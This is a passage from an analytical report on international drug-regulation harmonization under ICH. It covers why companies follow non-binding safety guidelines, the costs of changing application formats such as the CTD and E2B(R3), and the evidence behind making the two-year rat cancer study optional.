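Surveys outside ICH are less positive. The European industry federation reported problems with full implementation of E17 (EFPIA, 2021). SmartBrief's *Industry, regulators rally against barriers to innovation* describes a later ISPE survey in which 48 per cent of respondents called regulatory challenges a significant disincentive to investing in new technology. They complained in particular that regulators interpret ICH guidelines differently. Companies have their own reasons to complain about regulators, but these answers are compatible with high implementation figures, because two regulators can adopt the same text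 and still require different things.

The surveys are therefore good evidence of whether a regulator has formally adopted a guideline, which anyone can check against the regulator's published list, but weaker evidence of what happens when a sponsor submits an application. The founding regulators did report a gap between implementation and adherence, which makes the surveys more credible because the regulators had an interest in hiding it.

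### Why regulators adopt the guidelines

The reason ICH itself stresses for adopting its guidelines is access to new medicines. In its anniversary history, a former Japanese representative argued that one set of data can win approval from several authorities, and ICH reports similar views from other regulators. If so, companies should apply sooner in countries that accept the common data. The figures on application delays only partly support this. After countries became involved with ICH, the median delay fell in China, Brazil, Indonesia, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, but it rose in Singapore, India, Malaysia and South Korea. Most of the increases were small, though South Korea's was 77 days, or 63 per cent. Brazil's fall of 289 days is large enough to take seriously, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of it ICH caused.

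The claim that adopting existing guidelines saves expertise has better support, though the evidence comes from how regulators behave rather than from measured benefits. Australia adopts dozens of European, American and ICH texts without being required to. Writing 370 guidelines of its own would require specialists in fields from vaccines to inhalers, and companies would have to meet another set of rules. Reviewers still need training to apply an adopted text, so a shortage of capacity can lead a regulator to adopt a guideline and also slow its use.

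Some regulators want influence and standing. Brazil's regulator said that its seat on the Management Committee would give it more influence over international guidelines, according to Citeline's *Brazilian Regulator Wins Place On ICH Management Committee*. China made its Tier 2 announcement shortly before its own election, which fits the same motive. This motive would explain why regulators put effort into the guidelines that ICH counts, but it explains the safety guidelines less well because they are in the lowest tier. A wider reputation as a modern regulator that companies and patients can trust is also a plausible motive, but nobody has measured it.

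The last reason is reliance, in which a regulator uses a trusted authority's assessment in place of all or part of its own. This is easier if both expect the same evidence. *Harmonizing health* reports the share of applications for new medicines that companies submitted through reliance routes in 2021 and 2022. It was 72 per cent in Singapore, 45 per cent in Egypt and 38 per cent in Saudi Arabia, but 2 per cent in Brazil and zero in China and South Korea, even though those last three were full ICH members. Evidently, sharing guidelines does not by itself lead a regulator to accept another's judgement. *Harmonizing health* also acknowledges that reliance may be a cause of membership rather than a result, because regulators that already rely on others may be keener to join international bodies.

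Expertise and access to medicines therefore seem to be the main reasons, though influence is also important to members that want a seat on the committee. All three are reasons to follow the founding regulators rather than move ahead of them. A regulator that adopts a guideline because it lacks the specialists to write its own will seldom be able to show that the guideline is out of date.

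## Why companies follow guidelines that are not binding

Sponsors may leave out a study that a guideline recommends, but they seldom do. The Dutch government asked its public health institute whether the law was stopping companies from replacing animal tests. Vonk, van de Laar and colleagues (2015), in *Legal barriers for the use of alternatives to animal testing*, found no formal barrier in EU medicines law but judged the guidelines "almost as strong as formal law". One of the main reasons they gave was that companies make medicines for a world market.

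### One programme for many markets

According to Vonk and colleagues, the most cautious regulator determines how much risk a company can take, as it did in the 1980s. A sponsor normally develops a medicine once and submits the same animal studies everywhere, so a waiver from one regulator saves almost nothing if another important regulator wants the study. The same applies to the six-month monkey studies that the US regulator has stopped requiring for some antibodies, according to FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026).

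A late demand for a study costs a company far more than the study itself, mainly because of the delay. Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues (2024), who were industry members of the ICH group on cancer testing, estimate in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* that a two-year rat study can take up to four years from planning to final report. The sponsor usually books laboratory space at least a year ahead, and dosing lasts two years. Pathologists then examine more than 40 tissues from each of 500 to 700 rats, and their work, the statistics and the report can take another year or longer. A sponsor that starts early enough does all this during its clinical trials without delaying the medicine. If a regulator first asks for the study after reading the finished application, the medicine may be years late.

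ICH's guideline on the timing of nonclinical studies has a similar condition. A new laboratory method can replace a standard one if it is validated and "accepted by all ICH regulatory authorities". That wording dates from 2009, when ICH had only three regulators.

European plans for testing medicines in children show how one regulator's request can override another's judgement. Companies must agree a plan with EMA for every new medicine, and the plan may include a safety study in young animals. *From guideline to practice* (Tavares, Chien and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 127 plans that EMA approved between 2020 and 2023. Companies had proposed a new study in young animals in 36 of them. EMA removed 13 of these studies because it thought they would add too little. In three other plans, the company included the study because health authorities elsewhere had asked for it. Three in 36 is a small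 share, but it probably understates how often this happens, since a company could still run any of the 13 removed studies for a regulator outside Europe.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how little doubt it takes to keep a study going. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose that *k* important regulators decide independently, and that each accepts the omission of a study with probability *q*. The probability that all of them accept is *q*ᵏ. Let *C* be the cost of running the study on time, and *D* the loss if a regulator demands it late. The sponsor omits the study only if the expected loss is smaller than the cost:

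(1 − *q*ᵏ) × *D* < *C*

Let each regulator be 99 per cent likely to accept, the study cost $4 million, and a late demand cost $100 million.

| Important regulators | Risk of a late demand | Expected loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | $1.0 million | Omit |
| 3 | 3.0% | $3.0 million | Omit |
| 4 | 3.9% | $3.9 million | Omit |
| 5 | 4.9% | $4.9 million | Run |
| 10 | 9.6% | $9.6 million | Run |

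Adding the fifth regulator changes the sponsor's decision, even though it is as willing to accept as the other four. With 25 regulators, the sponsor would drop the study only if each were more than 99.8 per cent likely to accept.

Suppose one of the five accepts only half the time. The risk of a late demand rises to 52 per cent. If the other four promise to accept, the risk falls only to 50 per cent, and the sponsor still runs the study.

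The model treats every refusal as equally expensive, which overstates the loss in small markets. A company might launch later in a small country that insists on the study. According to Vahle and colleagues, companies generally seek approval first in the United States, Europe and Japan, and can use the answers they get there to predict how other countries' regulators will respond. If only those three markets matter, the sponsor in the example omits the study. But a small company that could not survive a $100 million loss might run the study even when the expected loss from omitting it is below $4 million.

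Regulators also do not decide independently, since they read the same data under the same guideline. If all five always reached the same decision, the risk would stay at 1 per cent and the sponsor would omit the study. If they were certain to agree in half of cases and decided independently in the rest, the risk would be about 3 per cent, still low enough to omit it. Real decisions on the two-year rat study seem closely correlated. By 2024, agencies had reached the same decision in 20 of the 22 cases reviewed by more than one of them, according to a former ICH expert quoted in Lhasa Limited's *Insights from the experts*.

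Advance advice changes the result even more. If every regulator answers before the sponsor has to start the study, a refusal only means that the sponsor runs the study after all. The sponsor no longer risks the large loss *D*, and its expected saving is *q*ᵏ × *C*, minus the cost of preparing the case. Suppose that each of five regulators is only 80 per cent likely to accept. Omitting the study without asking would lose $67 million on average, but asking first would save $1.3 million on average, before the cost of asking.

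A sponsor that runs the two-year rat study does not have to ask regulators whether it is needed. Skipping the study requires getting their answer early enough to run it if they insist. If the Phase 3 trials are short, there may not be enough time, because the argument for skipping the study rests mainly on a six-month rat study that sponsors tend to run late in development. ICH does not review individual medicines, so the sponsor has to ask each regulator separately. Industry representatives told Vahle and colleagues that they would like an answer within three to four months.

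### Laboratories, data and training

Even a sponsor that expects regulators to be reasonable will find the standard study easier to buy, because contract laboratories already have the animal rooms, trained staff and written procedures. Vahle and colleagues point out that an extra control group can mean finding more rooms, people and animals. A different kind of test is likely to be more disruptive. Shenton, Bousnina and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and insights from pharmaceutical companies*, collected 22 cases in which companies had replaced studies in large animals with new approach methods, such as human cell tests and computer models. Most of these methods had been adapted from earlier ones or designed for the purpose, so few could be bought ready-made.

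Good laboratory practice rules probably also make it harder to switch to new tests, though the evidence for this is thinner. These rules govern how a laboratory plans, records and checks a safety study, so that a regulator can trust the data. They do not require animal testing, but a laboratory has to write procedures and train staff before it can offer a new test under them. Laboratories did this work for the standard studies long ago.

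Old studies also make new ones of the same kind easier to interpret. Some untreated rats develop tumours, so pathologists compare a doubtful result with historical control data, the records of untreated animals in earlier studies. Japanese industry scientists have also catalogued patterns of rat tumours across 28 classes of drug. A new test using human cells starts without such an archive. The archive can also weaken the case for the old test, because a sponsor can use known patterns to argue that another two-year rat study would reveal nothing new.

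Sometimes an old test hinders the adoption of better ones, because regulators judge a new method by whether it gives the same results. *Regulatory Acceptance and Use of 3R Models* (Schiffelers, Blaauboer and colleagues, 2012) combined earlier research with about 20 interviews with regulators, companies and academics. It describes a 60-year-old animal test for the strength of rabies vaccines, with results that could vary by up to 400 per cent. A better method can hardly reproduce results that are so inconsistent. Less variable alternatives existed by 2012 but had not replaced the old test.

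Reviewers know the standard studies best. *Testing Chemical Safety* reports that regulators have long experience of reading traditional tests but are uncertain about complex data on gene activity. Vonk and colleagues found a similar problem with medicines and added that companies often do not know what regulators need to see. Both sides then fall back on the animal study. Reviewers also have reason to be cautious, since the public tends to blame the regulator when an approved medicine turns out to be dangerous. A European Commission official quoted by Schiffelers (2016), in *Animal Testing, 3R Models and Regulatory Acceptance*, would rather make no changes than make nine good ones and one bad one. Training can reduce this caution. According to ACT's toxicology webinar *ICH S1B(R1)*, the FDA has set up a forum where senior reviewers discuss sponsors' arguments for skipping the rat study.

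The first company to depart from a guideline takes a risk that later companies partly avoid. It pays for the new method and may face a delay, while its competitors learn what the regulator will accept, but only if somebody publishes the case, which often doesn't happen. FDA staff encouraged companies to publish successful examples, and Shenton and colleagues did their survey in response. Of their 22 cases, 13 involved a biological target that had already been tested in patients with earlier drugs, so most of these companies had earlier clinical evidence to draw on.

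### What companies say about their reasons

A survey of vaccine makers comes closest to a direct test of whether companies run studies they think uninformative. It covers the tests run on each batch before release, not the development studies in ICH's safety guidelines, but manufacturers face a similar choice when regulators accept different tests. *Integrating 3Rs approaches in WHO guidelines for the batch release testing* (Lilley, Coppens and colleagues, 2023) reports 30 responses from 25 manufacturers. Sixty-eight per cent said that some current animal tests were not fit for purpose. Sixty-six per cent said they ran only animal tests because every region's regulator accepted them, while 32 per cent used other methods where regulators allowed it.

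The abnormal toxicity test is an especially clear case. Laboratory staff inject a sample of the product into small animals and watch for illness or death. The World Health Organization dropped the test from its requirements in 2018 because it was unreliable and unspecific. Eighty per cent of respondents knew this, yet 57 per cent still ran the test. Lilley and colleagues suggest that some countries still require it, and that a manufacturer must apply to change an existing vaccine's licence before stopping. Applying takes work even where the regulator no longer wants the test.

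These answers support the strictest-regulator argument, but the support is weaker than the percentages make it look. There were only 30 responses, 21 of them from the Asia-Pacific region, and nobody knows how many manufacturers saw the survey and ignored it. The answer that 66 per cent chose also combined a practice with a reason, so a manufacturer that ran only animal tests because it trusted them had no obvious way to say so.

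Drug developers report similar worries. Shenton and colleagues surveyed 27 companies, which named the lack of harmonized acceptance around the world among their concerns about new approach methods. Most had sought regulators' advice before submitting such data. They also had scientific concerns about whether the methods predicted effects in patients and whether they gave false results. Fierce Biotech's *Regulation concerns keep non-animal models out* describes a separate survey of 350 people at drug companies, regulators and contract laboratories, in which 60 per cent gave regulation as a reason for not having started to use alternatives. Unfamiliarity may be a simpler explanation, since only 23 per cent of the whole group felt very familiar with any of the alternatives.

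Regulators often say that companies are too pessimistic about whether new methods will be accepted. One regulator interviewed in *Looking to the future of organ-on-chip and toxicity assessment* called it "simply not true" that regulators are interested only in fully validated technologies. The 22 cases that Shenton and colleagues collected support this. Regulators accepted the new methods in all of them and insisted on an additional animal study (a fertility test in monkeys) in only one.

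But companies chose to share these cases, and most involved cancer drugs, for which ICH already allows more flexibility. Many of the drugs also had no suitable animal species to test. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about a medicine that treats a milder disease and can readily be tested in rats and dogs. Following the guidelines can also be rational despite the high acceptance rate, because one additional study in 22 cases is 4.5 per cent, slightly above the 4 per cent at which the sponsor in the worked example stops taking the risk.

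### Useful studies and legal protection

Companies may also comply because the recommended studies are useful. An animal study can reveal effects on many organs at once, while most alternatives measure a single kind of harm. EMA agreed from the start that 17 of the 36 plans proposing a study in young animals needed one. *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*, from the international federation of drug manufacturers (IFPMA), also stresses that harmonization reduces duplicated work. A company may run the whole common set of studies to avoid that duplication, even if it doubts the value of one of them.

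The osteoporosis drug Forteo shows how hard it can be to judge whether a study was useful. In 1998, Eli Lilly stopped its clinical trials of the drug after rats in a cancer study developed bone tumours. Long studies in monkeys then suggested that the danger was specific to rodents, whose bones keep growing throughout life. The FDA approved the drug in 2002 with a warning and a limit on how long patients could take it, and relaxed both in 2020 after studies of patients found no increase in bone cancer. Vahle, who works at Lilly, and colleagues use the case to show the value of follow-up research. The rat study gave reasonable cause for alarm, and it took more than twenty years to establish that the danger did not apply to people.

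Legal protection is harder to assess. If a medicine injures patients, a company that ran every recommended study can argue that it met the accepted standard. Schiffelers lists a culture of litigation among the influences on whether new tests are accepted. The survey by Shenton and colleagues did not include liability among the concerns that companies could select, so it cannot show how much liability matters.

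Usefulness and fear of lawsuits do not seem to be the main reasons companies run the recommended studies, because companies often leave a study out when a guideline lets them argue against it. The ICH guideline on children's medicines asks sponsors to weigh the existing evidence before deciding whether they need a study in young animals. Tavares and colleagues reviewed 127 European plans for these medicines and found that 79 proposed no such study. EMA added one to only four of those.

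## The common application format and the cost of changing it

A sponsor that persuades regulators to drop a study still has to present the rest of its evidence in a fixed order. ICH agreed on that order in November 2000 in guideline M4, the Common Technical Document (CTD), a shared format for applications to sell a medicine. Until then, a company could have to write up the same studies in three ways. Japan required its own technical summary (the GAIYO), Europe asked for expert reports and tabulated summaries, and the FDA had separate guidance for US applications, according to EMA's *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)* (2021).

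### Five modules and no list of studies

| Module | Contents | Same in every region? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application forms, proposed label and other local documents | No |
| 2 | Overviews and summaries of the evidence | Yes |
| 3 | Quality: how the company makes and controls the medicine | Yes |
| 4 | Reports of nonclinical studies | Yes |
| 5 | Reports of clinical studies | Yes |

Module 1 is not formally part of the CTD, and each regulator decides what goes in it. ICH wanted the other four modules to be the same everywhere, down to page margins that work on both A4 and US paper. Applicants may adjust individual formats in the nonclinical and clinical summaries to present their data better, but they should not rearrange the whole document.

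In July 2003 the CTD became mandatory for new medicines in the EU and Japan and "strongly recommended" in the United States, according to EUPATI's *Format of the Submission*. By early 2025 ten countries and the EU accepted the electronic version, and many of them required it. RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations* lists China, Jordan and Saudi Arabia among them. ICH revised M4 four times between 2002 and 2016, but only to edit headings and numbering and to settle how applicants should divide the material into files, and the five modules have stayed the same.

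M4 specifies how a sponsor presents evidence but not which studies it does, so regulators could change the format and the required studies independently. For example, they could stop asking for the two-year rat study and leave the five modules as they are. A sponsor that gets approval for a test on human cells can file the report in Module 4, where the animal study would have gone.

Format changes are useful for measuring lock-in. When regulators are slow to replace a test, they may be waiting for evidence that the new one protects patients. They don't need such evidence for a new file format, so a long delay mostly reflects the cost of switching and the difficulty of getting everyone to switch together. ICH has tried to change formats twice in recent years.

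### Two new versions, agreed in 2013 and 2015

Companies file the CTD as a set of documents with a machine-readable index, which reviewers' software uses to place each document under its heading. In version 3.2.2 of this electronic format, the headings are built into the technical definition of the index, so any change to the CTD means updating the software. Version 4.0 takes the headings from lists of codes, which are easier to update. It also lets a company refer to a document it has already sent, or correct a manufacturer's name without sending the file again. People who write and read applications will notice little difference, because the modules and headings are unchanged. An FDA official described the changes as "under the hood" at a meeting covered in *FDA, EMA officials encourage companies to pilot eCTD 4.0* (Eglovitch, 2026).

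The other new version, E2B(R3), is an electronic format for reports of suspected side effects in individual patients. Companies send these reports to regulators' databases throughout a medicine's life. Under the previous version, E2B(R2), a company could mark a whole case as serious but not the particular reaction that made it serious. E2B(R3) records seriousness for each reaction and allows much longer comments. In *Mandatory use of international standard for the reporting of side effects*, EMA said it expected better data that staff could search and analyse more easily.

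| Format | Regulator | Accepted from | Required from |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B(R3), published 2013 | Japan | April 2016 | April 2019 |
| | EU | November 2017 | June 2022 |
| | United States | January 2024 | October 2026 |
| Version 4.0 of the electronic CTD, agreed December 2015 | Japan | April 2022 | April 2026 |
| | EU, central approval route | 2025 | Early 2028 (planned) |
| | United States | September 2024 | 2029 (planned) |
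| | Switzerland | 2027 (planned) | 2030 (planned) |
| | Canada | 2028 (planned) | 2030 (planned) |

The E2B(R3) dates for Japan and the EU come from training slides by ICH (2026), and the US dates come from FDA. These dates cover reports on medicines already on sale. The US began accepting the format for vaccines in 2015, and since April 2026 it has required commercial sponsors to use it for electronic reports from trials. The planned dates for version 4.0 come from ICH's August 2026 timetable, as reproduced in EXTEDO's *eCTD v4*. South Korea, Brazil and Australia have set no date for requiring version 4.0. The United Kingdom is still introducing version 3.2 and expects to require version 4.0 within two to three years.

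All three founding regulators now require E2B(R3), 13 years after ICH published it. If the FDA requires eCTD v4.0 in 2029 as planned, that standard will have taken at least as long. The EU and Canada have also postponed their dates for requiring it. In July 2025 the EU planned to require it in 2027 and Canada in 2029. EMA's *eCTD v4.0 implementation roadmap* gave December 2027 as the EU date, but ICH's 2026 timetable lists 2028 for the EU and 2030 for Canada.

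### Software, suppliers and parallel versions

Most companies buy the software that assembles an application, so they cannot switch until their supplier is ready. *eCTD v4.0 analysis based on first experiences in the US and Japan* (2025), an article by industry specialists who took part in the trials, lists the shortage of finished tools as one of the main obstacles. In the FDA's pilot, some products did not handle the new index terms properly. Staff also had to match long identification codes by hand to link a reply to the original application, which made mistakes more likely. Nobody had tested how to move an existing application from the old version to the new one, so companies had a reason to wait. Suppliers probably have little reason to finish a product for a country that keeps postponing its deadline.

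Japan's experience fits this account. Its regulator received only 7 formal applications in version 4.0 in the first year of voluntary use, 22 in the second and 41 in the third. *eCTD v4 実装促進のための情報提供* (齋藤 [Saito], 2025), a set of slides from the regulator, reports another 52 between April and mid-November 2025, as the deadline approached. Switching formats does not seem to have been very hard. One company took twice as long as usual to prepare its first applications in the new format, but its later ones took no longer than before.

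Regulators switch at different times, so global companies have to use both versions. For medicines already on sale, Japan accepted only E2B(R3) from April 2019, while the FDA could not receive it until January 2024. A company reporting electronically to both had to produce two formats for nearly five years. With version 4.0, a company filing new applications in Japan and Canada has to produce two formats for about two years, from April 2026 until Canada starts accepting the new version in 2028. The FDA has accepted both version 4.0 and its predecessor since 2024, so its late deadline does not force companies to duplicate work.

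Running two formats can also limit use of the better one. The main account of a case can be up to 100,000 characters long in E2B(R3), compared with 20,000 in the old version. ICH notes that companies may want to keep to the old limit anyway, so that exporting to the old format doesn't cut off the text. Some of the new format's capacity therefore goes unused everywhere until the last important regulator switches. Software can convert reports between the versions, but this reduces the quality of the data somewhat.

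Only part of the delay in adopting the new formats counts as lock-in. All the ICH parties had agreed that the formats were better, and a lack of evidence was not what held them up. EMA chose its E2B(R3) deadline after surveying whether companies were ready, which is a clear case of waiting in order to move together. In the United States, however, part of the delay came from the FDA's own late start on a computer project, which is not lock-in even if it looks the same from outside. The FDA's milestones for its drug database begin in 2019, six years after ICH published the format and four years after the agency had it working for vaccines.

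Brazil had less to replace. Its two older reporting systems could not handle E2B files, so in 2019 it chose VigiFlow, a ready-made system built on the new format and now used by about 100 national regulators. Companies were reporting through it by the end of 2020. Brazil still had to update its regulations and run pilots with 13 companies, but it did not have to build a database or convert an old E2B archive. EMA and the FDA offer web forms so that small companies with few reports do not have to buy new software.

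Adoption of version 4.0 has been so slow that its technical basis was already out of date when Japan made the format compulsory. It is built on HL7 version 3, a general standard for exchanging health data, whose developers have since moved on to a successor and no longer support its use for regulatory submissions. ICH experts reviewed the problem in 2019 and decided that they could manage with limited support. They may well have been right, since starting again would have meant another round of agreement and new software.

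### New templates on top of old ones

ICH agreed on M4Q, the part of M4 that covers quality, in November 2000 and edited its numbering and headings in 2002. It is now working on a second revision, a major one according to EMA's *ICH M4Q*. A concept paper appeared in November 2021 and a draft in May 2025. As of March 2026, ICH expected the new version to apply to new products from June 2027, according to Regulatory Focus' *Industry calls for synchronized implementation of ICH M4Q(R2)* (2026). PhRMA, the US industry association, supports the revision, partly because the current headings may not suit products that combine a drug with a device. It also likes a new section that gathers the most important quality information.

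The main complaints are about the transition. EMA's compilation of comments runs to 145 pages, according to the news item *ICH M4Q(R2)*. ICH's experts on the electronic format have decided to make all future changes to the CTD only in version 4.0 of that format. On current plans, the new quality section would start in June 2027, when Canada will still accept applications only in the old version. ICH also wants companies eventually to submit quality information as structured data instead of documents. AESGP, the European association for non-prescription medicines, fears that companies will have to convert their files twice, first to the new headings and then to the data format. For older products, it expects a great deal of work "without benefit regarding quality, safety and efficacy" (quoted in Eglovitch 2026, *Industry clamors for clearer guidance on transition to ICH M4Q(R2)*).

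Companies have an interest in avoiding this work, but the objection is reasonable, because rearranging the file of a medicine that has been on sale for twenty years adds no information about the medicine. PhRMA would apply the new structure to new molecules and let companies choose for older products. That would save conversion costs, but regulators would have to read two structures for as long as the older medicines stay on the market.

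ICH added another common format in November 2025, when it adopted M11, a template for clinical trial protocols. A protocol is the plan for a trial, and sponsors write it long before they apply to sell the medicine, so M11 does not change the CTD's five modules. M11 consists of a guideline, a template and a technical specification, and Swissmedic describes the template and specification as acceptable to all regulators in the ICH regions. *ICH announces new topics, adopts harmonized template for clinical trial protocols* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that ICH designed both to make electronic data exchange easier. Companies will have to learn the template and suppliers will have to build it into their products, but they will not have to support two versions at once until M11's first major revision. By then, years of protocols and software will depend on the present version.

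### What a fixed format gains and costs

The strongest argument for the common format is reuse. A company can send largely the same Modules 2 to 5 to every regulator and rewrite only Module 1, which takes less work than preparing three different applications. Version 4.0 should extend this by letting companies refer to documents they have already filed, but only where the applications are on the same server. This restriction will be a problem between the FDA's separate centres for drugs and biological products, and in the EU between medicines approved centrally and those approved by individual countries.

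The common format also makes applications easier to compare, since reviewers know where to look and can set two side by side. It is less clear that reviewers finish sooner. In 2000 ICH predicted that the CTD would "significantly reduce" the time and resources needed to compile an application and would make reviews easier. Good before-and-after measurements are hard to find, and review times also depend on staffing and on the medicines themselves. Some Japanese reviewers who had used version 4.0 said applications were easier to check when documents had informative titles, accurate links and manageable file sizes. These were individual opinions, as Saito cautions, and they concern how carefully an applicant prepares the documents, which matters in any version.

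Applicants spend some of their effort on meeting the format's requirements. Japan's regulator flagged one application because a document title contained a dash where the rules allowed only a hyphen. The rule exists because unusual characters can display differently on different computers, but correcting the title did not improve the application's scientific content.

Headings can also influence content. EMA describes M4Q as guidance on structure and format, and refers applicants to other guidelines for the data they need. Yet the draft revision has headings for a product's quality targets and overall control strategy, which belong to a particular approach to drug development set out in another ICH guideline, Q8. The consultancy Certara objected that the draft seemed to assume every company had already adopted this approach, when many had not. If so, a company that works differently must either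 leave those sections thin or change how it develops medicines. A format can therefore bring in expectations about the work itself without anyone formally requiring a new study. (The same could happen with AI model reports.)

There is much less evidence that companies fill in boxes only because the format includes them. Finding out would require comparing what applicants wrote with what reviewers used, which ICH did not attempt in its surveys. E2B(R3) does at least have codes for explaining why an item is missing, which the previous version lacked, so a company can give a reason instead of leaving an unexplained blank or entering something uninformative.

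## The two-year rat cancer study, 1995 to 2026

Dropping a safety study requires evidence that patients will be no worse off, unlike changing a file format. ICH took from 2012 to 2022 to make the two-year rat study optional for some medicines. The experts' publications from those years show how much of the decade they spent gathering evidence and how much they spent reaching agreement.

### How the rat became the standard

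The US National Cancer Institute developed the two-year rat study in the 1960s, according to Vahle and colleagues. By the time ICH began work, regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States all expected long cancer studies in two rodent species, usually rats and mice.

Cancer testing was the first safety topic ICH took up. Guideline S1A (1995) covers which medicines need it, mainly those that patients will take for six months or more in total. S1B (1997) covers which studies to run. It replaced the two long studies with one long study and a second that could be much shorter, such as a six-month test in genetically modified mice.

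S1B recommends the rat for the long study unless clear evidence favours another species. ICH's *Testing for Carcinogenicity of Pharmaceuticals* (2022), which reprints the 1997 text, gives the reasons. In six surveys of existing medicines, about twice as many compounds had caused tumours only in rats as only in mice. Regulators had very rarely acted against a medicine because of mouse tumours alone. Rats are also large enough for repeated blood samples.

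In the 1997 text, the experts already acknowledged that researchers could provoke cancer in rodents in many ways, some with "little or no relevance" to human risk. For example, some drugs make a rat's liver produce more of the enzymes that clear thyroid hormone. The pituitary gland responds by stimulating the thyroid, which may develop tumours after two years. Toxicologists consider this mechanism of limited relevance to patients.

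The two-year rat study remained in use because there was no alternative. FDA's *International Conference on Harmonisation; Proposed Change to Rodent Carcinogenicity Testing of Pharmaceuticals* (2013) notes that the relevance of lifetime rodent studies was "already highly debated" during the S1 negotiations, but the parties kept the basic strategy of testing in two species. A proposal to drop the mouse altogether won too little support.

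The study uses 500 to 700 rats and takes up to four years. Its cost is less well documented. The FDA's notice lists savings in development resources as one benefit of dropping the study but gives no figure.

### What the old studies showed

By 2010 companies had decades of finished rat studies in their files. Scientists at one US company went through 60 compounds and found that if a shorter study showed no overgrowth of cells in any organ, the two-year study was likely to find no tumours. Thirteen companies then pooled data on 182 compounds, and their trade association, PhRMA, published the analysis in 2011. It used three negative signals:

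- no warning signs under the microscope in the rats' organs after the long general toxicity study
- no evidence that the drug disturbed hormones
- no damage to genes or chromosomes in the genotoxicity tests

Of the compounds for which all three signals were negative, 82 per cent caused no tumours in the two-year study. The FDA thought the method could apply to around 30 to 40 per cent of compounds, or roughly 55 to 73 of the 182, so about a dozen drugs must have passed all three checks and still caused tumours in rats. The analysts judged those tumours to be of questionable relevance to people.

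Regulators asked what those missed drugs had in common. The European team found that most of the tumour-causing compounds caused tumours through their pharmacological action, so knowing what a drug does in the body should improve the prediction. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) describes a later analysis of 289 medicines that combined pharmacology with tissue findings. It correctly predicted 92 per cent of the drugs that did not cause cancer in rats and 98 per cent of those that did.

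These figures are impressive, but the analysts already knew the study results when they looked for patterns. Rules chosen that way usually fit old cases better than new ones. The old data also could not show whether regulators in different countries, reading the same file before the result was known, would agree that the rat study was unnecessary.

### Predicting the result in advance

ICH set up a prospective study to find out. Sponsors that were planning or already running a two-year rat study wrote an assessment predicting which tumours, if any, it would find and whether the result would be useful. They used evidence on the drug's biology, its genotoxicity, its effects on unintended targets, hormones and the immune system, and the results of the six-month rat study. A weight-of-evidence assessment like this considers all such data together to judge whether a further study is needed.

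A sponsor had to finish its assessment before the rats had been on the drug for 18 months, and could not use interim results. ICH later cut the limit to 14 months. Each regulator judged the assessment independently, without knowing the company or the compound. After the rat study ended, the regulators decided, without looking at the prediction, whether the drug had caused tumours, and then compared their finding with the prediction.

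Twenty-five sponsors sent 49 assessments between August 2013 and December 2017. The organisers excluded one because it contained interim data, and three sponsors could not supply the final rat report. That left 45 complete pairs. Sponsors and regulators sorted the drugs into four categories:

| Category | Cancer risk | Is the rat study useful? | Sponsors | Regulators | Rat result: tumours / none / unclear |
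|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly likely in people | No | 3 | 3 | 2 / 1 / 0 |
| 2 | Uncertain in people | Yes | 11 | 18 | 6 / 9 / 3 |
| 3a | Likely in rats, by a mechanism that does not apply to people | No | 14 | 12 | 4 / 5 / 3 |
| 3b | Highly unlikely in rats or people | No | 17 | 12 | 1 / 9 / 2 |

The regulators' column counts a drug under 3a or 3b if at least one regulator agreed with the sponsor.

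Predictions that a drug would cause no tumours were mostly correct. Among the 12 drugs in category 3b, only one clearly caused tumours. Predictions of which organs would develop tumours were much less accurate. In 11 of the 12 cases in category 3a, at least one expected type of tumour did not appear, and in five cases an unexpected type appeared. The regulators did not think any of the clearly drug-related tumours in category 3a indicated a risk to patients, because the mechanism did not apply to people or the dose was far above the human dose.

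A finished rat study can also be ambiguous. Regulators called eight of the 45 results unclear, and the sponsors had reported seven of those eight as negative. *The ICHS1 Regulatory Testing Paradigm of Carcinogenicity in rats* (van der Laan, Bourcier and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which female rats given an antiviral drug had more thyroid tumours. Some regulators considered the study positive because the increase passed a statistical threshold. Others considered it negative because the number of tumours was within the range seen in untreated rats. They generally agreed that the drug probably did not cause the increase, but the formal result could still affect the drug's label in some regions, particularly the United States.

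### The uterine cancers in case 122

Case 122 was a drug for heart muscle disease and irregular heartbeat. The sponsor and every regulator placed it in category 3b. In the two-year study, female rats developed uterine cancer at exposures only about twice those expected in patients.

In the six-month study, the rats' uteruses were markedly heavier than normal, with abnormal contents and signs of dilatation, at the same doses that later caused cancer. Neither the sponsor nor the regulators recognised this as a warning. Nobody has shown that the drug would cause cancer in women, but without the two-year study nobody would have known of the possible risk.

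ICH changed its criteria as a result. The final guideline treats unexplained changes in reproductive organ weight as possible evidence of a hormonal effect, even if hormone levels look normal. A sponsor with the same findings today would have to explain them or run the rat study.

One miss among the 12 drugs that every regulator had cleared is a rate of 8 per cent, but the sample is so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 38 per cent. The prospective study exposed a gap in the criteria but could not measure how often the improved criteria would fail.

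### Where the 27 per cent comes from

ICH's headline result is that sponsors could avoid about 27 per cent of two-year rat studies. The figure depends on how many regulators have to agree. These counts cover the drugs that sponsors placed in 3a or 3b:

| Who must accept that the study adds nothing | Cases out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor alone | 31 | 69% |
| The sponsor and at least one regulator | 24 | 53% |
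| The sponsor and all regulators but one | 13 | 29% |
| The sponsor and every participating regulator | 12 | 27% |

In 12 cases, at least one regulator would have let the sponsor skip a study that another wanted. A company selling worldwide would still have had to run the study to satisfy the strictest regulator, as explained earlier. Those 12 studies used between 6,000 and 8,400 animals.

In 11 of the 12 cases that make up the gap, at least two regulators took the stricter view, so allowing a single dissenter adds only one case. Bourcier and colleagues also report that the objectors generally varied from case to case, so the data do not support blaming one stubborn regulator. For an antiviral with a new target, some regulators wanted more information about how the body breaks the drug down. For a drug against inflammatory disease, the regulators chose three different categories. These look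 like ordinary scientific disagreements, but under a rule of unanimity they mean the study has to be done.

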